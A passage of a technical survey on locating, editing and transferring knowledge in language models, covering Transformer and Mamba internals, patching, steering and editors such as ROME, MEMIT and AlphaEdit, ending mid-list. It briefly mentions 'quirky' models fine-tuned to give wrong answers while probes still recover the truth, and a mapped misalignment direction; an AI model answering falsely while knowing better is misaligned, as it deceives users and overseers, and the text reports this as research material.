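# Locating and editing knowledge inside neural networks, and moving it between architectures

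## Background: where a language model holds information

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until its predictions are good, and in the process the network learns to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". No engineer entered that fact, and no file inside the model lists it. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, try to find where such a fact is stored, change it there, and transfer it, or something like it, to a different network. They also look for concepts, such as whether a statement is true or a review is positive, and skills, such as copying a name from earlier in the text.

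### One prompt through a Transformer

GPT-2, Llama and Gemma use the Transformer design. A Transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an example from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), the name "Pietro Mennea" becomes four tokens (Piet, ro, Men, nea). An embedding table then supplies a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The version of GPT-2 in that paper has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 48 layers above the embedding table.

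That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. If r is the vector before a layer, the vector after it is

r′ = r + a + m

where a comes from the layer's attention part and m from its feed-forward part, the MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The stream also has no preferred axes: one could rotate every vector in it, rotate the matrices that touch it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. The 700th number in one model's stream therefore has no reason to correspond to the 700th number in another's, which becomes a practical problem as soon as anyone tries to move a vector between models.

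Attention is the only part of a Transformer that moves information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. For every token, a head computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. It scores the current token and each earlier one by taking the dot product of the current token's q with that token's k and dividing by the square root of the head's width. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. Later tokens get zero weight, so "Tower" can receive information from "Eiffel" but not from "city", which comes after it.

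The MLP works on each position separately:

m = W_out σ(W_in(r + a))

Here W_in and W_out are weight matrices and σ is a nonlinear function. Researchers often interpret this as a memory, in which W_in detects a pattern in the vector and W_out supplies what to add when the pattern is present.

For prompts like the Eiffel Tower one, Geva and colleagues traced three steps in GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token, "Tower". Information about the relation, "is in the city of", moves to the final token, "of". Attention in the upper layers then brings the matching attribute from "Tower" to "of".

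They found this by disabling parts of the model. For the first step, they took the 50 words ranked highest by the vector at the last subject token and measured the share related to the subject. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs at that token in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention there cut it by less than 30%. Blocking the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The account is incomplete, because attention visibly delivered the answer in only 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, and the rest relied on some other route.

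The model multiplies the last layer's vector at "of" by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which gives each token a score. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and "Paris" is the answer if its probability is the highest.

### The same prompt through Mamba

Attention needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory grows with the text. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, built a language model that has no attention and no separate MLP layers. It is a state-space model, a recurrent network that goes through the text token by token and compresses the past into a state of fixed size. For each channel of a layer's input x, the layer computes

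hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

The state after token t is hₜ. Aₜ sets how much of the old state survives, Bₜ how the new token enters, and Cₜ how the layer reads its output from the state. In earlier state-space models these three were the same at every step, so the model could not keep a name and drop a filler word. Mamba makes them depend on the current token. (Strictly, the matrix A stays fixed and the token sets a step size Δ, with Aₜ = exp(ΔₜA).) Gu and Dao work out the simplest case, a state of one number, where the recurrence becomes

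hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

with gₜ between 0 and 1. When gₜ is near 0 the token leaves the state alone. When it is near 1 the token wipes the state and takes its place.

At the end of the Eiffel Tower prompt, a Transformer layer processing the final "of" still has separate keys and values for "Eiffel" and "Tower". A Mamba layer has one state that combines information from all the earlier tokens, so the layer can't recover anything that state lost while processing "is in the city".

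Around the recurrence sits a unit called the MambaBlock, which the model repeats at every layer. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, write its output as

o = W_o(s ⊗ g)

The vector s has passed through a short convolution, which mixes neighboring tokens, and then through the state-space recurrence. The gate g comes from the current token alone. The symbol ⊗ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so a gate value near zero suppresses the corresponding entry of s. The block then adds o to a residual stream like the one in a Transformer. The path through s serves the same function as attention, but nothing in the block corresponds to the MLP, which makes it harder to repeat in Mamba an experiment that located facts in MLPs.

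Linear attention uses queries, keys and values as ordinary attention does, but it sums the past into one matrix of fixed size instead of storing it token by token. In the plain form that *Kalman Delta Networks* (Bui, Huang and Ying, 2026) gives, the layer adds the product of each token's key and value to the matrix, S ← S + kvᵀ, and a later token reads the matrix with its query, Sᵀq.

Hybrid models put a few ordinary attention layers among many recurrent ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three linear-attention layers for each ordinary one, and IBM's Granite 4.0-H has four attention layers out of forty (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026, *Who Asks, Who Answers*). Large models now use this design too, including the 120-billion-parameter hybrid that NVIDIA (2026) describes in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*.

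### Weights and activations, facts and skills

A language model holds information such as "Paris" in both its weights and its activations. The weights are the numbers that training fixes, and they turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so changing them affects all later runs. The activations are the vectors that the network computes at each layer for each token of a given input, so a change to one lasts only for that run. According to Geva and colleagues, the weights of the early MLPs always hold the Eiffel Tower's attributes, while the activation at "Tower" holds them only during a given run. They also found some storage in attention. In 30.2% of the cases where attention delivered the answer in GPT-2, a head's own weights linked the subject to the attribute.

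Some information exists only in a model's activations, not in its weights. For example, Zeng and colleagues test models on prompts that list eight invented pairs, such as mango=wood, and then ask for one of the values. The model did not learn these pairs in training, and its activations hold them only while the prompt is in context.

In this literature, a fact is usually a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is in the city of, Paris). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper behind the ROME editing method, found that GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement reversed, so changing both takes two edits. The paper did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

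A skill is a procedure that works on inputs that are new to the network. Gu and Dao give the example of a simple kind of copying. If "Harry Potter has appeared once in a text, the network should predict "Potter" after the next "Harry", and it should do the same for any other pair of words. A skill has no object that can be overwritten, the way Paris can be overwritten with Rome in a fact. One correct answer does not show that the network has the skill, so an experimenter has to test it on many new inputs.

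Facts and skills can also build up differently inside the same network. Zeng and colleagues cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each of its 32 layers and fed the unfinished vector to the output stage. Scores on six general question sets rose steadily as they kept more layers. Performance at looking up a value in the prompt stayed at chance until they kept layer 19, an ordinary attention layer, and then jumped to 0.67 of the full model's performance (on a scale where guessing is zero). With 24 layers, the model reached 0.94 of its full lookup performance but only 0.47 of its full performance on the question sets. Those sets mix facts with commonsense reasoning, so the steady rise is not a clean measure of stored facts, and the jump in lookup is the stronger result.

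### Probing, steering, patching and editing

Four operations recur in nearly every experiment on this subject. Two of them use a direction, a unit vector in activation space that stands for a concept. The simplest direction is the mean difference. Run the model on texts that have the concept and on texts that lack it, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

A direction can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a trained dictionary that breaks an activation into a few features out of many.

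Probing tests whether a model's activations contain information about a concept. A probe can be a single direction w, which scores an activation r by the dot product w·r, or a small trained classifier. A good probe gives higher scores to texts with the concept than to texts without it. Probing doesn't change the model, and it shows that information is present in an activation but not whether later layers use it.

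Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations at run time, without changing the weights. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the form r + α‖r‖w, where r is the activation, w is the steering vector, and α sets the steering strength relative to the length of r.

The best direction for steering a model can differ from the best direction for probing it. Suppose two groups of texts differ only along one axis, and scatter along this axis is correlated with scatter along a second axis unrelated to the concept. The best probe then subtracts some of the second axis to cancel the noise, so pushing the activation along that probe also moves it along the irrelevant axis. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, holding the side effect on unrelated text constant. For truthfulness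 and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference between the group means than the best probing direction was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

Activation patching, also called causal tracing, copies an activation from one run into another. It takes three runs. In the clean run the prompt is the original one and the model answers "Paris". In the corrupted run the experimenter damages the subject, by adding noise to its embedding or by swapping in another subject, say the Colosseum. The patched run repeats the corrupted one with a single activation copied over from the clean run. Sen Sharma and colleagues measure how far the copy restores the answer:

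indirect effect = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

where each p is the probability of "Paris" in that run. If it is 0.8 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 0.4 after the patch, the indirect effect is 0.5. A high value needs some care. Copying the residual stream at the last token in a late layer restores nearly everything in any model, because by then most of the computation is over. High values in earlier layers at "Tower" are more informative.

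Editing changes the weights. The best-known form, which ROME uses, is a rank-one edit: it adds to one weight matrix W a matrix Δ, the product of one column vector and one row vector, chosen so that

(W + Δ)k* ≈ v*

The key k* is the matrix's input for the subject, and v* is an output that leads the model to the new answer. The edit is the same kind of operation as a linear-attention layer's write, kvᵀ, but it changes the weights instead of a state that vanishes after the prompt. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, used a successor of ROME that spreads the change over several layers to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in Gemma-2-2B, and Rome became the model's top answer to the prompt. A full test also checks whether the edit holds when the prompt is reworded and whether the model's locations for other landmarks stay the same.

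### Architecture and family

An architecture is the kind of computation a network is built from, such as Transformer, state-space or hybrid. A model family is one developer's series of models, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Researchers often write "cross-architecture" when they mean "cross-family", but the difference is important in this report.

Llama and Gemma come from different companies and differ in training data, width and number of layers, but both are Transformers. Each has attention that moves information between positions and MLPs that process it in place, so a part of one has an obvious counterpart in the other. Carrying a steering vector from Llama to Gemma is an achievement, given that their axes are unrelated, but it does not cross architectures in the strong sense. That would require a transfer between a Transformer and a network such as Mamba, where the MLP has no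 counterpart. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) carried directions across 110 ordered pairs of models from five families, all of them Transformers. Of the three models in Sadeghi and Becker's study, only Qwen3.5-9B is a hybrid.

Model family can also affect where a network handles a fact, even when the architecture is the same. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) patched activations at the last subject token in several Transformers. Early MLPs mattered most in GPT-2 and Llama, while early attention layers mattered most in a Qwen2.5 model and a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen.

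### What a result on two models can establish

Papers that compare networks make three different claims, often in similar words.

The weakest claim is that the same method works on both architectures. Sen Sharma and colleagues ran patching and rank-one edits on Mamba-2.8b and on Pythia-2.8b, a Transformer of the same size. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tested steering and probing on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent model. In such experiments, researchers build each tool separately for each model and transfer nothing between models. Success is evidence that the method applies across architectures, and perhaps that both networks organize recall similarly.

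A stronger claim is that two models have similar representations, meaning that their activations match, usually after a fitted transformation such as a rotation or an affine map (a matrix and an offset). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. The paper separately tests whether one model's vectors can control another, using concepts left out when fitting the rotation. A separate test is necessary because information common to several models can be readable from each of them but have little influence on their predictions, as in work by Usama and Chang that Armstrong and colleagues cite.

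The strongest claim is that something taken from one model has its effect in another. To test this, the experimenter has to intervene in the receiving model and watch its behavior. The experiment also needs controls, because a hard enough push in any direction will change the output. Armstrong and colleagues describe a study by Syed that mapped a misalignment direction across four model families. The mapped direction changed behavior, but random directions changed it about as much.

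Even after a successful transfer, it may be unclear whether the intervention elicited an ability that the receiving model already had or added one that it lacked. A clear case of elicitation is the "quirky" model, which researchers fine-tune to give wrong answers. A simple probe can still recover the right answer from its activations, so the knowledge was there throughout. The Rome edit, by contrast, adds a false association, and distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's outputs or activations, can add a great deal.

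Many striking results fall somewhere in between. Zeng and colleagues removed from Granite 4.0-1B the block of recurrent layers that determines which entry of a list the model looks up, and its accuracy fell to 0.01. When they inserted the corresponding block from Qwen3.5-0.8B, using linear maps to join the two, accuracy rose to 0.92. A donor block with its recurrent part switched off reached only 0.28. The donor's computation clearly worked inside a network with a different recurrent mechanism. But the intact Granite model had scored at least 0.99 on the same task, so the transplant restored an ability rather than adding one, and the rest of the model had been trained to work with a block of that kind. To show that a transplant can add an ability, an experiment would need a receiver that fails the task beforehand, however the experimenter words the prompt and even with worked examples in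 it, and passes afterward.

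## Rewriting one fact in GPT

Most later work on locating and editing facts builds on an experiment by Kevin Meng, David Bau, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first used activation patching to find which parts of GPT-2 XL, a Transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, matter when it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They then changed one weight matrix there so that the model would answer "Paris", and measured what else changed.

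### Tracing the fact

The tracing used 1,000 true statements and the clean, corrupted and patched runs described in the previous section. To corrupt the subject, the researchers added random noise to the embeddings of its tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. They then restored activations to their clean values one at a time, each at a single token and layer.

In the paper, the indirect effect is the increase in the probability of the right answer when the activation is restored, without normalization. The noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, which is the scale for judging the effects.

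Two places stood out. The late site is in the last layers at the final token of the prompt, where restoring an activation has a large effect in any model. The early site is in the middle layers at the last token of the subject (for "Space Needle", the fragment "le"). Restoring a single activation there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoring only the MLPs' contributions at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

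An activation at the early site could matter because it already contains the answer, or because MLPs in higher layers turn it into the answer. The researchers tested this by restoring an activation while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Activations in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention to its corrupted outputs instead produced no such pattern. The researchers concluded that middle MLPs recall the subject's properties at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

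### The edit

Tracing works on activations. The next step was to test whether the weights at the early site store the fact, using Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME changes the output matrix W of a single MLP. It treats W as a memory that returns the value Wk for a subject's key k.

Suppose the layer stores many such pairs, with the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. If training has made W the best least-squares fit to WK ≈ V, then

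WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

To insert a new pair (k\*, v\*), ROME looks for the matrix W′ that minimizes the error on the old pairs, ‖W′K − V‖², while meeting the constraint W′k\* = v\* exactly. With a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Write C for KKᵀ, the second moment of the keys. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and since C is symmetric,

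W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k\* and requiring the result to equal v\* fixes Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Nobody has a list of the keys a model stores, so the researchers estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. They could do this because the formula needs only C, and multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the result.

They compute k\* by placing the subject after 50 short random texts and averaging the vectors that enter W. They use gradient descent to find v\*, a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token. A second term in the objective penalizes any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the building as the same kind of thing. The search doesn't change any weights.

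A two-dimensional example shows how the edit affects other facts. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, and let k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 1). The old value for k\* is (1, 0), so Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The edit works, since W′k\* = (0, 1). The key (0, 1) is perpendicular to k\* and keeps its old value. But the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with k\*, and its value moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). Changing a fact about another subject in this way, because its key resembles the edited one, is called interference.

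C determines which other keys the edit affects most. Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) occurs far more often than any other key, so that C = I + 9uuᵀ. The same edit then moves the value for u only to about (0.51, 0.89). The value for the key (0, 1), which the edit left unchanged before, now moves from (0, 1) to about (0.64, 0.36). ROME protects the values for keys that are common in the sample used to estimate C, but this can increase the change to the values for rare keys.

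### Scores on CounterFact

To measure edits, the researchers built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", to which a model assigns low probability before editing. Efficacy is the share of cases in which the edited model gives the new object (medicine) a higher probability than the true one (physics). The paraphrase score applies the same test to rewordings. Specificity, or the neighborhood score, measures how often the edited model still gives the true object the higher probability for related subjects that share it, such as other physicists.

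On 7,500 CounterFact records, the scores for GPT-2 XL in percent were:

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on weight change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a network trained to predict weight changes | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Every editor in the table except ROME either fails on rewordings or damages neighboring facts. On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9 on the edited fact, 99.1 on rewordings and 78.9 on neighboring facts. The researchers also tried the edit at other tokens and layers. It worked best at the last subject token and generalized best around layer 18, near the early site. They took this as support for the tracing results. The next section examines whether tracing reliably identifies the best layer to edit.

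The edited model also added false details that the edit had not specified. After the Curie edit, GPT-2 XL edited with ROME wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from 50 edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than text from fine-tuning with limited weight changes, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

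These metrics are lenient. Efficacy compares only two probabilities, so an edit can pass even when the model gives a third word the highest probability. Each edit also started from a fresh copy of the model.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Their editor, MEMIT, puts the new keys and values into matrices K₁ and V₁ and minimizes the total squared error on old and new pairs together. With R = V₁ − WK₁, the gap between the new values and what the layer currently returns, the solution is

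Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the second moment of the old keys, multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly to protect them. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) presents ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective. ROME demands that the new fact hold exactly, while MEMIT accepts some error on it. In the small example, with C₀ the identity, MEMIT moves the value for k\* only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), and the value for (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 1.1), half as far as ROME does.

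MEMIT makes up for the softer edit by spreading it over several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, where tracing experiments showed that MLPs matter. For each fact, MEMIT first finds a layer 8 activation that would produce the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply one-sixth of the change needed to reach that activation. Because this edit alters every layer above it, MEMIT reruns the model before editing layer 4 to supply one-fifth of the change still needed. This continues up to layer 8, which supplies the remainder.

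After 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on efficacy, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on specificity. ROME, applied one fact after another, scored about 50% on all three, which is chance level because each test compares two probabilities.

MEMIT still trades new facts against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the trade-off with a projection. They collect keys K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and find the directions in which those keys have almost no extent (eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.01). A matrix P projects onto these directions, and AlphaEdit allows only changes of the form ΔP. Since PK₀ ≈ 0,

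(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

so the layer returns almost the same values as before for every preserved key, however large Δ is. The full solution is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which AlphaEdit also tries not to disturb.

In a two-dimensional example where the key to preserve is (0.6, 0.8), the only direction left for the edit is (0.8, −0.6). Without the regularizing term I, the edited matrix has rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). It sends k\* to (0, 1), as required, and the preserved key to exactly (0.6, 0.8). The unprotected key (0, 1) moves to (0.75, 0.25). If that key needed protection too, no direction would remain and the edit would be impossible. The same limit applies to a real layer, which has thousands of dimensions.

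Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100. AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on efficacy, 94.2% on paraphrases and 67.9% on specificity, while MEMIT scored 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6%. The unedited model's specificity was 89.5%, so AlphaEdit lowered it by about 22 points. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled keys, not every fact in the model. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced AlphaEdit's three scores to within about a point. The method did less well on some newer models. On Llama 3.2 1B, for example, specificity fell from 85.1% to 60.0%.

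### Implied and reversed facts

If a person becomes a citizen of Japan, the head of state of that person's country changes too. The RippleEdits and MQuAKE benchmarks test whether an edit carries over to such implied facts. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested three edited models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 213 such questions from MQuAKE, which they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. After ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact, the models answered 30% correctly. With CaKE, an editor that adds practice questions requiring such reasoning, they answered 27% to 34% correctly. With their original facts, the same models answered 51% to 54% of the corresponding questions correctly.

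AlphaEdit did better on these questions, at 46% to 53%, but got only 2% to 12% on questions that describe the edited subject without naming it. ROME's formula shows why, since the key k\* comes from the subject's name and a question without the name may never produce that key.

Shi used patching to find out why fine-tuning fails. In the question about the head of state, the model has to represent "the country of citizenship of" the person before it can look up the leader. Shi replaced the activation at the end of that phrase with the unedited model's activation for the new country in a neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B this raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% for every fine-tuning method tested. So the model could still look up the leader, but fine-tuning had left the old country, or something close to it, at the point where the lookup begins.

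Shi's editor, LEGIBLE, adds this requirement to the training. One loss term pulls the activation for the phrase toward the model's own activation for the new country, and another keeps the activation for the same phrase steady for three other people. Accuracy on the 213 questions rose to 71%, 62% and 63% on the three models. On the matching part of RippleEdits it was 63%, 49% and 56%, against about 30% for CaKE. These are the strongest results on implied facts among recent editors. However, LEGIBLE preserved only 46% to 66% of the model's correct answers about other subjects of the same relation, while AlphaEdit preserved more than 90%. LEGIBLE also trained a separate small adapter for each edit in the MQuAKE tests, so its scores there don't measure how it would handle thousands of edits in one set of weights.

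ROME also needs a second edit to change the reversed form of a statement, and Meng and colleagues name the same limitation for MEMIT. The prompt "The CEO of Apple is" produces a key for Apple, not for Tim Cook, so an edit to Tim Cook's key affects the answer only to the extent that the two keys overlap.

### When the model answers freely

Most of the scores so far come from reading the model's output probabilities. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had edited models answer questions in their own words. They collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, used editors to insert the right answers where a model had been wrong, and asked again. They made each edit to a fresh model. Earlier papers had reported success of about 96%. In this test, the average over six editors on Llama-2-7b-chat was 38.5%, with 58.5% for ROME and 55.2% for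 MEMIT.

The new questions were somewhat harder, but most of the gap came from the scoring. In the usual test, the evaluator feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks whether it predicts each next token, which is called teacher forcing. Even if the model gets the first token wrong, it receives the correct one before predicting the second. The usual test also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues changed one setting at a time on Llama 3 8B. Letting the model stop on its own lowered ROME's score from 95.4% to 47.8%. Many answers began correctly and then went wrong. One edited model gave "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" as the first Nobel laureate in physics and then kept repeating the name.

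The scoring method can reverse a ranking of editing methods. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), MEMIT came first on CounterFact when the test compared the new object with the old one, and last under the other two scoring methods. A high CounterFact score therefore shows that an edit shifted the model's preference between two words, which is much weaker than a usable correction.

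### Thousands of edits in sequence

In practice, corrections arrive over months, and each one changes a model that already contains the earlier ones. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. The model got steadily worse at recalling neighboring facts and lost earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT, until it eventually collapsed. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with free-form answers. After 1,000 edits made one at a time with either method, each of the three models they tried answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly.

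AlphaEdit delays the collapse. Suresh and Hariharan found that it remained stable up to 3,000 edits, the most the original paper had tried, but declined after about 5,000. The model's general abilities also declined, as did its performance on a test of when it refuses requests.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, give an explanation. MEMIT can handle 10,000 facts in a single batch because it solves for all of them together. If it takes them one at a time and ignores the earlier ones, each edit adds its own change to the weights, and in the worst case the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. For methods that take earlier keys into account, as AlphaEdit does, the worst case grows with the logarithm of that number. Liu and colleagues derived an update whose worst case does not grow at all. In rearranged form it is

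Wⱼ₊₁ = Wⱼ + λ(v − Wⱼk)kᵀA⁻¹

where k and v are the new key and value, λ is the weight on new facts, and A is a running sum over the preserved keys and the keys of all edits so far, including the new one. Each step corrects only what the current weights still get wrong. At every point the result equals that of a single batch edit with all the facts so far, as long as the keys and target values come from the original model. The equality is exact for one layer, or for several with independent targets.

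With this update, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer the highest probability for 91.3% of CounterFact facts after 10,000 single edits, and for 49.0% of the paraphrases. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after all 10,000. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports 78.5% for its own editor after 10,000 CounterFact edits of a Qwen3 model, and zero for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Neither the 91.3% nor the 78.5% measures free answers. Collapse under sequential editing is thus largely a fault of the update rule, and researchers have fixed much of it. Results for neighboring facts were worse. BetaEdit's specificity, on a stricter measure than ROME's, fell from 14.0% before editing to 3.8%, and that of Liu and colleagues' editor fell to 8.8%.

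Editing can also destroy abilities unrelated to the edited facts. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss of mathematical and coding ability to the text sample used to estimate C. Editors usually use Wikipedia, which contains little mathematics or code, so the keys for those tasks get little protection, like the rare key (0, 1) in the example with an unequal C. *Moir* instead computes C from text that the model generates from a single random token. With this sample, Qwen3-8B still solved 79.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K after 20,000 batched AlphaEdit edits, compared with 10.9% with the Wikipedia sample.

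### Many edits and free answers together

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) tested their editor, *CrispEdit*, under more demanding conditions. They made 3,000 edits in Llama 3 8B Instruct, had another language model judge its free answers, and then tested its general ability. CrispEdit fine-tunes five MLP matrices. At each step, it removes the part of the weight change that lies in high-curvature directions, where even a small change would make the model noticeably worse on a sample of ordinary text. AlphaEdit keeps a layer's output the same for the preserved keys, whereas CrispEdit lets it change as long as the model's predictions do not get worse. Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, their constraint permits every change AlphaEdit's permits, and usually many more.

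The table shows the percentage of edited questions the model answered correctly, with and without instructions that set up a question-answering task. It also shows the model's MMLU and GSM8K scores after editing. zsRE and WikiBigEdit are two other sets of facts.

| Edited facts | Editor | With instructions | Without | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | – | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| zsRE | AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 |
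| zsRE | CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 37.5 |
| CounterFact | CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
| WikiBigEdit | AlphaEdit | 72.9 | 73.9 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| WikiBigEdit | CrispEdit | 77.0 | 28.4 | 69.3 | 74.0 |

MEMIT scored almost zero on the edited questions in all three sets. CrispEdit's main advantage over AlphaEdit is that it does less damage to the rest of the model. It also made the zsRE edits in about four minutes, while AlphaEdit took more than seven hours. But when questions came without instructions, the model edited with AlphaEdit answered more of them correctly on two of the three sets, by a wide margin on WikiBigEdit.

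Two other editors are reported to handle many more edits. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) argues that fine-tuning had a bad reputation only because researchers trained on each fact to completion before starting the next. Its editor, LocFT-BF, goes through all the facts repeatedly in small batches, as ordinary training does, and the paper reports 100,000 edits without loss of general ability. When Ikram and colleagues tested LocFT-BF by letting the model answer freely, the model kept its general ability, but success on the edited facts dropped sharply between 3,000 and 10,000 edits. They attribute the drop to LocFT-BF changing only one layer.

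*HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) leaves the original weights unchanged and attaches a table of keys and values to one MLP. The paper reports an overall score above 0.93 on zsRE after 50,000 edits. A separate table avoids interference with the stored weights, but an edit works only if a freely worded question retrieves the right entry. In Yang and colleagues' sequential test, GRACE, an older editor of this type, left unrelated answers unchanged but got about 2% of the edited questions right.

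## Does finding a fact tell you where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues edited middle MLPs because tracing had pointed to them, and the edits worked. But they compared averages over many facts. If tracing locates each fact, a fact traced to layer 17 should be easier to change at layer 17 than at layer 5. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact and found almost no connection between where tracing located a fact and where editing it worked best.

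### Tracing and edit success, fact by fact

Hase and colleagues used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact they traced the MLPs, restoring five neighboring layers at a time, and kept the largest effect at any token. They then made ROME edits at nine layers between 1 and 28, one layer at a time. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in probability it achieved for the new object:

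rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

An edit that raises "Paris" from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. Facts with strong tracing effects at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to change there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet both methods work well on average.

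A regression supported the same conclusion. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. But ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28, so most of the variance probably comes from edits failing there, which left little for tracing to explain.

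The other experiments are harder to dismiss in this way. Hase and colleagues suspected that inserting a false fact was simply the wrong task, so they tried four more that resemble tracing more closely:

- Tracing reversal: make the model give the answer it gave when noise had damaged the subject.
- Fact erasure: lower the probability of the true answer.
- Fact amplification: raise the probability of the true answer.
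- Fact forcing: make the model give the true answer even with noise on the subject.

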